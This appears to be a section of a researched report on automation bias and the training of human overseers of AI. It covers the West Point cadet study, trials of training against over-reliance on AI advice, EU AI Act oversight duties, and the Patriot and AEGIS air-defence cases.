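Overall, the cadets trusted AI about as much as the public did. On a questionnaire about attitudes to AI, scored from 0 to 1, the cadets averaged 0.61 and the public 0.59. A survey that reported only this score would not have shown how differently the two groups responded to wrong advice.

Individual statements separated them more clearly. Kahn and colleagues subtracted the percentage of people who disagreed with each statement from the percentage who agreed:

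| Statement about AI | Cadets | Public aged 25 or under |
|---|---|---|
| It has many beneficial applications | +87.7 | +72.5 |
| It is exciting | +79.5 | +61.6 |
| It is dangerous | +36.2 | +16.2 |
| It is sinister | −32.8 | +6.9 |
| It is, on balance, more accurate than humans | −6.9 | +26.6 |

The last statement is the most relevant to whether to accept an AI's advice. The cadets were more enthusiastic about AI in general but less inclined to think it was more accurate than people. The date may explain part of this difference, since by 2025 many people had seen chatbots make mistakes.

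The cadets also responded more to what they learned about the adviser. They changed their answers after 8.5% of recommendations from well-tested advisers and 4.6% from those still in testing. For the young members of the public, the rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. (The paper's tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as those in its text, but the cadets' rate is well below the public's in both.)

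Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The habit is sensible because an extensively tested system usually deserves more trust than an untested one. In this experiment, however, the description was unrelated to accuracy, so it could not help the cadets who relied on it tell a right recommendation from a wrong one.

### Did education make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets less prone to automation bias, though they say they cannot definitively prove it. The main difficulty is that cadets chose a military career and West Point selected them, so they may have differed from other students before they enrolled.

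One likely difference is ability at this task. The public scored 52% in practice, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, even with feedback and no time limit. Many may not have learned to recognise the aircraft, or may not have been trying. People who are guessing have little reason to keep their first answer.

The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five pictures measure skill only roughly. Someone who can identify 70% of such pictures in the long run still has a 47% chance of getting three or fewer right out of five, no better than many weaker participants. The adjustment therefore removes only part of the influence of skill. It may also miss differences in effort, since cadets who expect to command soldiers may have taken an exercise about enemy aircraft more seriously than members of an online survey panel did.

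The model does not support an explanation based on AI knowledge. The cadets scored much higher on AI background than the original 9,000, and 14% of them answered both quiz questions correctly, compared with 0.28%. If AI knowledge had protected the cadets, people with more AI background should have been less likely to follow wrong advice, but in the model they were not. Practice scores did not predict errors either, so the model does not support an explanation based on skill. However, 870 trials may have been too few to detect a modest effect of AI background or skill. The model also allowed only for a steady increase or decrease with AI background, whereas the earlier paper had found a rise followed by a fall.

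That earlier curve does not explain the cadets' behaviour, although Kahn and colleagues argue that the cadets were closer to its well-informed end. With the original weights for familiarity, knowledge and experience, the published averages give scores of about 0.39 for the cadets and 0.25 for the young public. At those scores, the fitted curve predicts switching rates of about 25% and 24%. In the paper's tables, the cadets switched 14% of the time and the young public 23%. The calculation is approximate, partly because the two papers define experience slightly differently, but something other than the measured AI background seems to have made the cadets keep their answers.

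Their response to human advisers supports this. The cadets changed their answers after 6.1% of recommendations from a human analyst and 6.5% of those from the AI, compared with 11.1% and 12.1% for the public. They switched a little over half as often as the public with either adviser. Lessons about AI should mainly affect how people treat AI, whereas a general reluctance to change one's mind, whether from skill, confidence or military training, would affect responses to both.

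### Three more years with AI

Another problem is that chatbots came into wide use during the three years between the surveys. Among US adults under 30, the share who had used ChatGPT rose from 33% in 2023 to 58% in 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026). The cadets might have been warier because they had used chatbots and seen them fail, or because the news had made AI's mistakes better known. Either could have made civilians of the same age warier too.

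Kahn and colleagues defend the comparison with three arguments. One is that recognising aircraft does not depend on technological knowledge, so people should be as good at it in 2025 as in 2022. This is reasonable, but the experiment mainly measured how people responded to advice, which could have changed even if their skill had not.

They also doubt that the average person's understanding of AI had changed much, especially outside the United States. Using a chatbot is not the same as understanding it, and Pew's figures cover only Americans. But even a little exposure between the two test dates could bias the comparison in either direction. According to the earlier paper, people who move from no AI background to a middling amount become more likely to switch, so a public sample tested in 2025 might have followed the AI more often than the one tested in 2022. The cadets' advantage would then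 have been larger. If people had instead learned from chatbots' mistakes, it would have been smaller.

Kahn and colleagues' remaining argument is that training is the most important difference between the groups, and that the public sample's earlier date does not change this. This assumes much of what the comparison was supposed to establish. They also accept that some of the cadets' higher scores for AI background are due to greater exposure to AI tools since 2022.

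Nationality may matter too. The cadets attended an American academy, while the young members of the public came from nine countries, including Japan, Russia and Sweden. Horowitz and Kahn adjusted for country in the original experiment, but the model that compares the cadets with the public does not. It does adjust for sex, which is useful because 72% of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the public.

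### What the cadets had been taught

The cadets had received some teaching about AI. *Embracing the Future* (Grazier, 2025), an article for the academy's alumni association, describes a compulsory computing course, usually taken in the first year, in which cadets explore AI's strengths and weaknesses. Cadets outside engineering and computer science later take a course on how machine-learning systems work. All cadets also take a philosophy course with a practical session on the ethics of autonomous weapons. The academy's theme for 2024–25 was "The Human and the Machine".

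But many of the cadets surveyed in May 2025 had probably missed some of the newer teaching. The first-year course added a generative AI project only in spring 2024, and cadets who took it then as first-years would have been finishing their second year at the time of the survey. The youngest respondent was 21 and the average age was almost 23, so most had probably taken the older version. The class of 2029, which arrived after the survey, was the first required to take a new introductory course in computing and AI, according to West Point's *Advancing Military Leadership in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*.

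The researchers also did not record how much AI teaching each cadet had received, so they could not check whether cadets who had more made fewer errors. General military training might matter more than lessons about AI. Cadets practise making decisions under pressure, which could help them stick to a well-founded judgement. This explanation would fit their similar response to human and AI advisers, but the experiment did not test it.

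Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) goes further than the evidence. Its headline presents the effect of training as a finding, and the article describes the error as trusting a mistaken chatbot, although participants only saw a recommendation attributed to an algorithm. Horowitz is more careful in the same article, saying that training to reduce automation bias "could be effective" and that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the wider military.

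Testing civilians and cadets in the same year would remove the difference in test dates. Testing cadets when they arrive and again before they graduate would show whether they improve, though they would grow older and use newer AI in the meantime. Only experiments that assign training at random can separate its effects from those of selection and exposure.

### Beyond one academy and one task

Other soldiers may respond differently. *Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close replica of an AI system used to choose targets. According to Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the study found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike could cause high collateral damage. When the system explained its recommendations, the aversion weakened and participants evaluated them more thoughtfully.

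The two military studies do not necessarily conflict. The cadets also tended to keep their own answers, and identifying an aircraft in a survey is very different from deciding whether to approve an air strike. But the Israeli result suggests that resistance to an AI can also be under-reliance.

Automation bias appears to vary in size with the task, the system's design and how accountable people are for the outcome, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Participants could often check the aircraft within seconds, so even a real advantage on this task might not carry over to a chatbot's written answers, which take longer to check.

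### People of the same age

The cadets and the public were close in age, averaging 22.8 and 22.1 years, but the public followed wrong advice about twice as often. Across the full nine-country sample, age differences of decades barely affected how often people switched. Being a cadet tested in 2025 would have predicted better than age whether someone resisted a wrong recommendation.

This is evidence against assuming that all members of a generation have the same relationship with AI. It does not show the effect of growing up with chatbots, because neither group did. The cadets were about 20 when ChatGPT appeared, so they were "AI natives" only in a loose sense.

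Although the cadets were close in age and attended the same academy, their AI background scores ranged from 0 to 0.90, and their practice scores ranged from none correct to all correct.

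## Trials of training against over-reliance

West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than other people their age, but they were not randomly assigned to military education. For more than 25 years, researchers have run experiments comparing people who received particular training with people who did not. The first studied students at simulated controls, and the latest study school pupils and doctors who use chatbots.

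Training can reduce over-reliance by helping people tell correct answers from incorrect ones, or merely by making them accept fewer answers of both kinds. Several of the trials reduced over-reliance, but few clearly improved people's ability to tell the difference. Most tested people within hours or days of the training.

### Explaining automation bias to students

In a second experiment for NASA, Skitka gave 144 students the joystick task with its gauges, map and fallible automated aid. Some worked alone and others in pairs. The researchers told one group that they could check the aid's directives against the instruments, and another that they must. They told a third group that they must check, and also taught them that people tend to over-rely on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" next to every directive.

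Students told that they could check followed an average of 3.84 out of six wrong directives. Those told that they must check followed 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement. Those who had also learned about the errors followed 2.59, about a third fewer than the first group. The "Verify" prompt made no difference.

None of the instructions reduced omission errors. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern in *Automation bias and errors* (2000). To catch an unannounced event, the students had to keep watching the gauges while steering, as if they had no aid.

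The trained students still followed 43% of the wrong directives, although they had just learned about the problem and knew the gauges were always right. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That is fair if "prevented" means eliminated, but reducing commission errors by a third with a short explanation would still be useful.

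The experiment counted only errors, so it cannot show whether training also made students ignore correct directives. The students could check the aid by glancing at a gauge, but people who doubt a chatbot's account of a historical event have no similarly quick way to check it.

### Letting trainees see the machine fail

Another approach is to let people experience a machine's failures instead of telling them about the failures. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The students first spent four hours learning to find and manage faults by hand. On another day, they practised with an automated aid that announced faults, diagnosed them and recommended repairs.

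The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During practice, the aid missed two of the ten faults for half of the students, and the experimenter told these students after each practice unit how well they had detected the faults. The aid worked perfectly for the other half. All the students then ran the system for 100 minutes, during which the aid missed two faults and then gave a false diagnosis. One student did not follow the instructions, which left 23 in the analysis.

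| Result in the test | Saw the aid miss faults in practice | Only received the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute before a fault, while the aid was silent | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 18% | 22% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

Practice with failures therefore reduced omission errors, which Skitka's instructions had not done. The students who had only been warned caught up after a single real failure, probably because the fault they overlooked eventually pushed the readings far outside their limits. One instance of such clear feedback was more effective than the warning. With about a dozen students in each group, the exact percentages are very uncertain, but the first difference is too large to attribute to chance.

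The benefit did not extend to the false diagnosis. Students who had learned that the aid could miss faults were no more likely to question its diagnoses of the faults it found. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper with the opposite result. Trainees who had seen false diagnoses during practice later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only received a warning, but they did not watch the system more closely while the aid was not reporting a fault.

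The trainees showed what Lee and See call specificity, trusting each of the aid's functions separately according to the failures they had seen. Such trust is sensible, but it means that training has to include every important kind of failure. That is manageable for an aid with two functions. It is harder for a chatbot, which can invent a reference, get a date wrong, make a mistake in arithmetic or leave out a drug's side effect. Practice with one of these failures may do little to prepare users for the others.

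Checking also did not guarantee that students would notice the error. About a fifth of those who followed the false diagnosis had looked at all the readings needed to see that it was wrong. On the first nine faults, students who later caught the error had looked at 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who followed the false diagnosis.

People may learn more from an aid's failures than from an equal amount of time when it works properly. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed and whether the failure was their first or second. They found that failures had especially strong effects. This helps instructors, who can arrange failures that a user of a reliable system might not encounter for years.

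### Lessons in checking sources

The laboratory trainees learned about one machine, but schools need to teach habits that work on many sources. The Stanford group tried to do this by teaching what it calls lateral reading, the fact-checkers' method of leaving an unfamiliar website to find out who is behind it. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) reports a field experiment in one urban school district. The researchers trained high-school teachers, who then gave six one-hour lessons over three months as part of a government course that the district required.

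Wineburg and colleagues report that students in the experimental classrooms became significantly better at judging the credibility of online material, based on tests taken before and after the lessons. The published abstract describes a comparison of matched classrooms, while the researchers' own summary calls the analysis cluster-randomised, which would mean that chance decided which groups of students got the lessons. Either way, the researchers did not assign students individually, so differences between teachers or classes could account for some of the gain.

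Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021) found in *Lateral reading* that university students can also learn the method from an online course taken in their own time.

The field experiment on these lessons is the best evidence that ordinary schools can teach students to check what they read. PISA offers only a correlation between science scores and lessons in assessing AI output. The experiment also measured something closer to discrimination than a count of rejected sources, since students had to judge how credible the material was. But it concerned websites, and lateral reading is harder to use on a chatbot's answers. Students with the same habit might look up a chatbot's statement elsewhere, but only if they already doubted it.

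### Two lessons about chatbots

Two recent trials gave teenagers lessons about chatbots and then tested how they responded to good and bad output. They reached nearly opposite results.

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, studied 36 Estonian students aged 18 or 19. The students were randomly assigned to read either a general introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also explained how it works, where it fails and how to use it well, with screenshots of real mistakes. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the longer text. All the students then saw eight mathematical puzzles, each with an answer from ChatGPT, and decided whether to use it. Four of the answers were wrong.

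*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* reports a longer lesson. Pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French middle school attended a two-hour workshop on how chatbots produce text and why fluent answers can be wrong. They discussed flawed answers together, then in small groups predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and improved the prompt. Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed. The researchers did not tell the pupils this.

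The table compares the two trials. The French figures concern prompts, so "good" means a complete prompt and "bad" an incomplete one.

| Group | Accepted when good | Accepted when bad | Discrimination, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, general introduction | 80.9% | 55.9% | 25.0 |
| Estonia, text on AI literacy | 63.2% | 48.7% | 14.5 |
| France, no workshop | 79.2% | 66.7% | 12.5 |
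| France, workshop | 74.4% | 51.5% | 22.9 |

In Estonia, the text made students reject more of ChatGPT's right answers and had no clear effect on how many wrong ones they accepted. If anything, students got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. But the trial was too small to rule out a real benefit. Its published averages are compatible with anything from a 27-point fall in over-reliance to a 13-point rise. Puppart and Aru also cite two earlier trials, with other kinds of AI, in which short texts reduced over-reliance.

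The difficulty of the puzzles may have been the main obstacle. In 69 cases, students rejected a wrong answer from ChatGPT and then chose from four other options, one of them correct. They picked the correct one 22 times (32%), little better than the 25% expected from guessing. Students who cannot solve a puzzle have trouble recognising a bad solution, however much they know about chatbots. Students who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones.

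The French workshop produced better results. Pupils who attended used fewer incomplete prompts, while their use of complete ones hardly changed. When they used an incomplete prompt, they asked the chatbot a follow-up question 59% of the time, against 28% for the other pupils. Their judgements of whether the chatbot's answers were correct also depended more on the quality of the prompt. This is the closest any of these school trials came to showing that pupils got better at telling good AI output from bad.

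The evidence is still mixed, because the improvement in telling complete prompts from incomplete ones was not statistically significant. The researchers measured it with *d′*, a signal detection statistic that is zero when a person cannot tell two things apart. It averaged 0.53 after the workshop and 0.28 without it. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* suggests that the workshop may have done more to help pupils act on doubts they already had than to make those doubts more accurate.

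Classes attended the workshop according to their timetables rather than by random assignment, so the workshop pupils may have been better at science to begin with. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and including them could have changed the results. Final answers were only modestly better in any case, averaging 11.4 out of 20 with the workshop and 10.3 without it.

Judging the training by pupils' opinions of their own knowledge would have been misleading in both countries. The Estonian students who read the longer text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but rejected more correct answers. The French pupils' behaviour changed after the workshop, but their answers to a questionnaire about AI barely did.

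### Twenty hours of training for doctors

In a trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy each worked through six written cases in 75 minutes. The training had covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The doctors could consult ChatGPT's recommendations and ordinary medical references, but did not have to.

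*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that randomly assigned doctors to receive either unaltered recommendations or recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Doctors who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 8 to 20. Doctors with unaltered recommendations ranked the right diagnosis first 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the other group.

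These averages include three cases in which the second group's advice was also sound. If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, the loss in those cases was twice the average, and doctors put the right diagnosis first in only about 62% of them. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the loss may have been even larger among those who saw the errors.

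The trial shows that doctors can complete a fairly long course in AI literacy and still be misled by a chatbot they were free to ignore. It did not test whether the course helped, since both groups had taken it and the comparison was between good and bad advice. If the errors would have lowered untrained doctors' scores by 28 points instead of 14, the training would have halved the damage, but the trial's results would look the same. Measuring the effect of the course would require two more groups of doctors who had not yet taken it.

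Knowing that ChatGPT makes mistakes may also not help a doctor much because, as Sánchez suggests, a written diagnosis is hard to check.

### Warnings and disclaimers

Warnings are so easy to give that even a small benefit would make them worthwhile. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, asked people to sort geometric shapes into categories in one experiment, and to tell real images from AI-generated ones in another. Participants received advice that they believed came from an AI, and its quality dropped partway through. The researchers told some participants to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice, and gave others neutral instructions.

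The call for scepticism did not improve performance and tended to make it worse, according to a summary by TRR 318, the research centre behind the project. Tobias Peters, one of the two researchers, said it had hardly any effect on how people used the advice. Participants did notice when the advice got worse, and trusted it less. They learned this from the errors, as Bahner's trainees had, and the warning did not add to what they learned.

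A disclaimer did better in one part of a larger experiment. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, recruited 400 US adults, who averaged 43.5 years old. Each answered two hard logic questions from the law-school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o, an AI model, and answered again. The advice came in one of four forms:

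- the ordinary answer with an explanation
- the same answer with a reminder to verify the information
- the same answer with the words the model was least sure of highlighted in red or pink
- the reasoning alone, so that people had to work out the recommended answer themselves

Bo and colleagues judged the results by dividing the rate at which people followed helpful advice by the rate at which they followed unhelpful advice. A ratio of 1 means that people's choices did not depend on the quality of the advice. But the ratio can rise without people getting better at telling helpful advice from unhelpful advice. If someone goes from following 60% of the helpful advice and 40% of the unhelpful to following 40% and 20%, the ratio rises from 1.5 to 2, but the gap between the two rates is still 20 percentage points.

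On the logic questions, the reminder was the only change that significantly improved this ratio. It also passed the stricter test, because people followed more of the right advice and less of the wrong. The highlighting and the missing conclusion made people better at keeping their own answer when the advice was wrong, but also seemed to make them less inclined to follow advice that was right. On the jars, none of the three changes improved the ratio, possibly because a reader can recheck a logical argument and find the flaw but can't count beans hidden in the middle of a jar.

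People's confidence was not a safeguard either, because it generally rose more after they made the wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after they made the right one.

The reminder's success is surprising because Skitka's "Verify" prompt carried much the same message and failed. Bo's participants saw the reminder only four times, while Skitka's students saw the prompt with every directive in four simulated flights. Bo and colleagues expect a fixed disclaimer to lose its effect because people learn to ignore warnings that are usually unnecessary. People who use a chatbot every day have already seen its standard warning hundreds of times.

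### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Instead of training users, designers can require them to commit to an answer before they see the machine's. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) lists this and delaying the AI's recommendation among the methods researchers have studied for reducing over-reliance. It also notes that explanations of an AI's decisions do not by themselves reduce over-reliance. Bo and colleagues cite research in which delays and other small obstacles that make people think before they accept advice were effective.

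The method could plausibly work because people who have worked out their own answer can compare it with the AI's and recheck the points where the two differ. It also keeps them practising the task, which could slow the loss of skill that worries researchers in medicine.

It is hard to establish how much people are protected from over-reliance by answering before they see the AI's answer, because most researchers use this step to measure reliance and so have no comparison group that saw the AI's answer immediately. Bo and colleagues warn that showing the advice together with the question can make over-reliance look artificially high, which implies that answering first reduces it.

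Such experiments do show how much over-reliance remains. The Swedish medical students and doctors who diagnosed eardrums gave their own answers before seeing the AI's, but still abandoned more than half of the correct ones that it contradicted. Bo's participants got 36% of the logic questions right alone and 46% with the AI's advice. They would have reached 62% if they had chosen the right answer whenever either they or the AI had it.

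In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then asked them to rank the possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate, 26 became less accurate and 94 did not change. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than the unchanged students did, so they knew it had changed their minds but apparently not whether it had helped.

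Hayden and colleagues had no comparison group, so their figures cannot show what the lecture or the order of answering contributed. Most of the changes students made to their answers were improvements, however, and weaker students gained the most from the AI. A rule discouraging students from ever changing their first answer would have prevented 26 losses but also 65 gains.

Answering first also does not suit every use of AI. It works when there is a definite decision to make, such as a diagnosis. Someone drafting a report with an AI tool wants to keep writing without interruption, and there may be no single answer to commit to.

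### Which kind of training works best?

The trials tested four kinds of intervention: facts about AI, warnings, practice with errors, and designs that make people answer before seeing the AI's answer. The interventions differed in whether they changed how people responded to wrong output, right output or both.

| Intervention | Effect on accepting wrong output | Effect on accepting right output | Discrimination |
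|---|---|---|---|
| Facts: short text on ChatGPT (Puppart and Aru) | No clear change | Fell | No better, perhaps worse |
| Facts: explanation of automation bias (Skitka) | Fewer commission errors, same omission errors | Not measured | Unknown |
| Warning: call for scepticism (Peters and Scharlau) | Little change | Little change | No better |
| Warning: reminder to verify (Bo and colleagues) | Fell on logic questions | Rose on logic questions | Better on one task of two |
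| Practice: missed faults (Bahner and colleagues) | Fewer omission errors at first, same commission errors | Not measured | Unknown, but more checking |
| Practice: two-hour workshop (*Teaching Students to Question the Machine*) | Fell for incomplete prompts | Little change for complete prompts | Better for answers, unclear for prompts |
| Answering first | Seems to fall, but much remains | Seldom compared | Seldom compared |

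Practice looks the most promising. It changed what people did in both trials that used it, and the gain in the French trial did not come from general distrust. Watching an aid miss a fault teaches a trainee what to look for and when, which reading that AI makes mistakes does not.

However, the interventions also differed in length. The Estonian students read for about four minutes, and the French pupils worked for two hours. A two-hour lecture of facts might have done as well as the workshop, which itself included an explanation of how chatbots work. None of these trials compared all four kinds of intervention on the same task with equal time, so the ranking is provisional.

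Students who see only a system's mistakes in training may conclude that it is worse than it is. Puppart and Aru recommend that lessons also show tasks that chatbots do reliably. Practice that mixes right and wrong answers, and reveals which were which, would train people to tell them apart as well as to be careful.

### How long the effects last

Little of this evidence concerns lasting change. Skitka's and Bahner's participants and the Estonian students were tested straight after training, and the French pupils were tested two days later. The lateral reading lessons were the longest of the school programmes, at three months, but a test at the end of a course is weak evidence of what students do a year later.

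A four-week study gives some reason to expect the effects of training to fade. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), people judged whether items were true or fake, first alone, then with the help of a persuasive chatbot, then alone again. They repeated this after two and four weeks. They were much more accurate with the chatbot's help. But their unaided accuracy fell from one session to the next, by about 3.5 percentage points before talking to the chatbot and about 7.7 points just after.

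The chatbot in this study corrected people but did not teach them to question it, so the decline does not show that training against over-reliance fails. It does show that people can receive good answers for a month without getting better at judging for themselves. The researchers suggest that short-term dependence or tiredness explains part of the drop, and tiredness alone would be less worrying. Still, the result is some evidence against the idea that people improve their judgement simply by working with an accurate assistant.

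Some effects may last too long. In experiments by Peters and Scharlau, trust did not return to its original level after the advice improved again. A lesson built around the mistakes of a 2026 chatbot could similarly leave students relying too little on a much better one in 2030. Training would then need reminders and regular updates with new examples of what current systems get right and wrong.

### Do younger people or regular users gain more?

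The trials provide almost no evidence on whether people who grew up with AI benefit more from training. Participants ranged from French 13-year-olds to middle-aged US adults, but each group received a different intervention. The French pupils did better after their lesson than the older Estonian students did after theirs, but this could be due to lesson length, the tasks or how researchers assigned the groups. To compare ages fairly, researchers would have to give teenagers and adults the same lesson and include an untrained group of each.

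There is slightly more evidence on familiarity. Before the science problems, the French pupils answered a questionnaire on topics including how well they knew ChatGPT's limits, how reliable they found it and how useful it was for school. Their scores had almost no correlation with their performance (0.01) and did not reliably predict how they handled prompts or answers. The questionnaire is a rough measure because it mixed familiarity with attitudes and nobody had validated it for this age group. Still, pupils who felt comfortable with chatbots were not noticeably better at using them, and a teacher could not have used the questionnaire to decide who might skip the workshop.

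## What laws and military rules require of human overseers

The trials suggest that people need training to oversee AI well, but that many kinds of training help little. The European Union's AI Act and the main international texts on military AI call for training, and none of them allows youth or familiarity with AI to replace it. But they don't require evidence that a trained overseer can tell a system's right outputs from its wrong ones.

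### Three duties in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that ranks job applicants or helps decide who receives welfare benefits. It distinguishes providers, who develop a system, from deployers, the organisations that use it.

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's edition of the act, requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names.

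Making overseers aware of automation bias is a modest goal, since a lesson on it only partly protected Skitka's students. A provider may also never meet the people who oversee its product, and might try to fulfill this duty with a paragraph in the manual.

*Article 26*, also in the European Commission's edition, separately requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. Authority matters because a person who spots an error may not feel free to act on it, like the radiologists who said they would follow up an AI's doubtful finding for legal reasons. The article does not define competence, set a minimum amount of training or require a test.

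Article 4 covers AI literacy and applies to ordinary AI systems as well as high-risk ones. From February 2025, providers and deployers had to ensure a "sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff, according to the law firm CMS's *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act*. The European Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers* warned that only asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough.

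### What changed in 2026

In July 2026 the EU amended the act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Providers and deployers must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff, but they need not guarantee any specific level of literacy for any individual. The EU's stated reasons are that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular.

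According to interface, a European think tank, compliance now depends on adopting measures that suit the systems, the staff and the circumstances. An employer could therefore run a reasonable course, find that some employees had learned little, and still comply. The practical change may be smaller than it appears from the wording, since the old version did not require employers to test their staff either.

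The omnibus did not reword Articles 14 and 26, but it delayed them:

| Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4, AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | In force, with the weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for listed uses such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

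Article 4 is therefore the only one of the three that applies in December 2026. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards meant to help providers comply are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and are still working on the rest. Providers have no finished European standard for effective oversight.

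The rules cover a high-risk system that is already on the market when they start to apply only if its design later changes significantly. A company that buys recruitment software in November 2027 might never have to appoint a competent overseer for it if the design stays much the same. Providers and deployers of existing systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Someone who was ten when ChatGPT appeared will be 17 or 18 by then and could be starting work in a benefits office.

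The omnibus also lets the Commission limit Article 14 and several other requirements where existing product law gives at least equal protection. The Commission must specify these cases by August 2027. The omnibus moves AI in machinery almost entirely to separate machinery rules. The Commission must add requirements like those in Article 14 to these rules, but Article 26 is not on the list of provisions to carry over. Manufacturers would then have to make robots that people can oversee, but any duty on the factory to choose a competent overseer would have to come from other law.

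### Training in the military texts

By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Under a provision of the declaration that Kahn and colleagues quote in their study of West Point cadets, states should train the personnel who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand what it can and cannot do, so that they can make sound judgements and "mitigate the risk of automation bias".

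The declaration's training provision goes further than Article 14 of the AI Act because it aims to reduce automation bias as well as make people aware of it. It also covers commanders who approve the use of a system without operating it. But the declaration is a political commitment with no legal force, and the provision does not explain how a state would know whether its training had worked.

Countries have also discussed automation bias in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Kahn and colleagues cite a May 2025 draft that calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The draft lets states choose the measures, which could include redesigning a weapon. The word "detect" is promising, because a state can detect automation bias only by checking how its operators respond when a system is wrong. But diplomats were still negotiating the text,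 and "as much as possible" would let each state decide how much was enough.

### Patriot and AEGIS

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS show how much the content of training matters. Both systems use radar to detect and track aircraft and missiles, and guide missiles to intercept them. They can identify a target and fire without human input, while a person watches and can stop them. Kahn and colleagues compared the two in a 2024 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) because the Army and Navy gave the crews of similar machines very different roles.

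| | Patriot (Army) | AEGIS (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Crew's role | Supervise a system that fights in automatic mode by default | Identify contacts themselves, even when the system is in an automatic mode |
| Training | Rote drills more than judgement | Stressed the crew's responsibility and warned that equipment can fail |
| Worst accident described | Misidentified friendly aircraft in two incidents in 2003; three people died | Shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988; nearly 300 people died |
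| System's identification | Wrong | Right |

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default and noted that crews have very little time to decide about a ballistic missile. That is a good reason to let a machine act quickly against missiles, but a weaker reason to let it do so against aircraft that may be friendly. The Patriot missile system had also performed well in the 1991 Gulf War, which gave crews another reason to trust it. They learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question.

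In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode and a person approved firing at a misidentified target. Human approval did not prevent these commission errors. In its review, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also blamed the system's displays, software and operating rules, so the crews' training was only part of the cause.

The Army had trained the Patriot crews, so they would have met a rule that required only trained operators. Their training may have made them more likely to defer to the machine. The Political Declaration partly avoids this problem by stating what training should achieve, and Article 26 does so less directly by requiring competence as well as training.

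The Navy's approach did not prevent disaster either. The cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian ships when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655. AEGIS correctly showed a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft. The crew had received warnings of a possible attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit the USS *Stark* a year earlier.

In the cadet study, Kahn and colleagues present the *Vincennes* as a case of algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected the system's output. In their CSET study, they say more cautiously that the crew did not seem to recognise what the system showed. The difference matters for training because lessons in when to trust a machine might help a crew that distrusts it, but a crew that misreads a display under stress needs a clearer display or practice under pressure.

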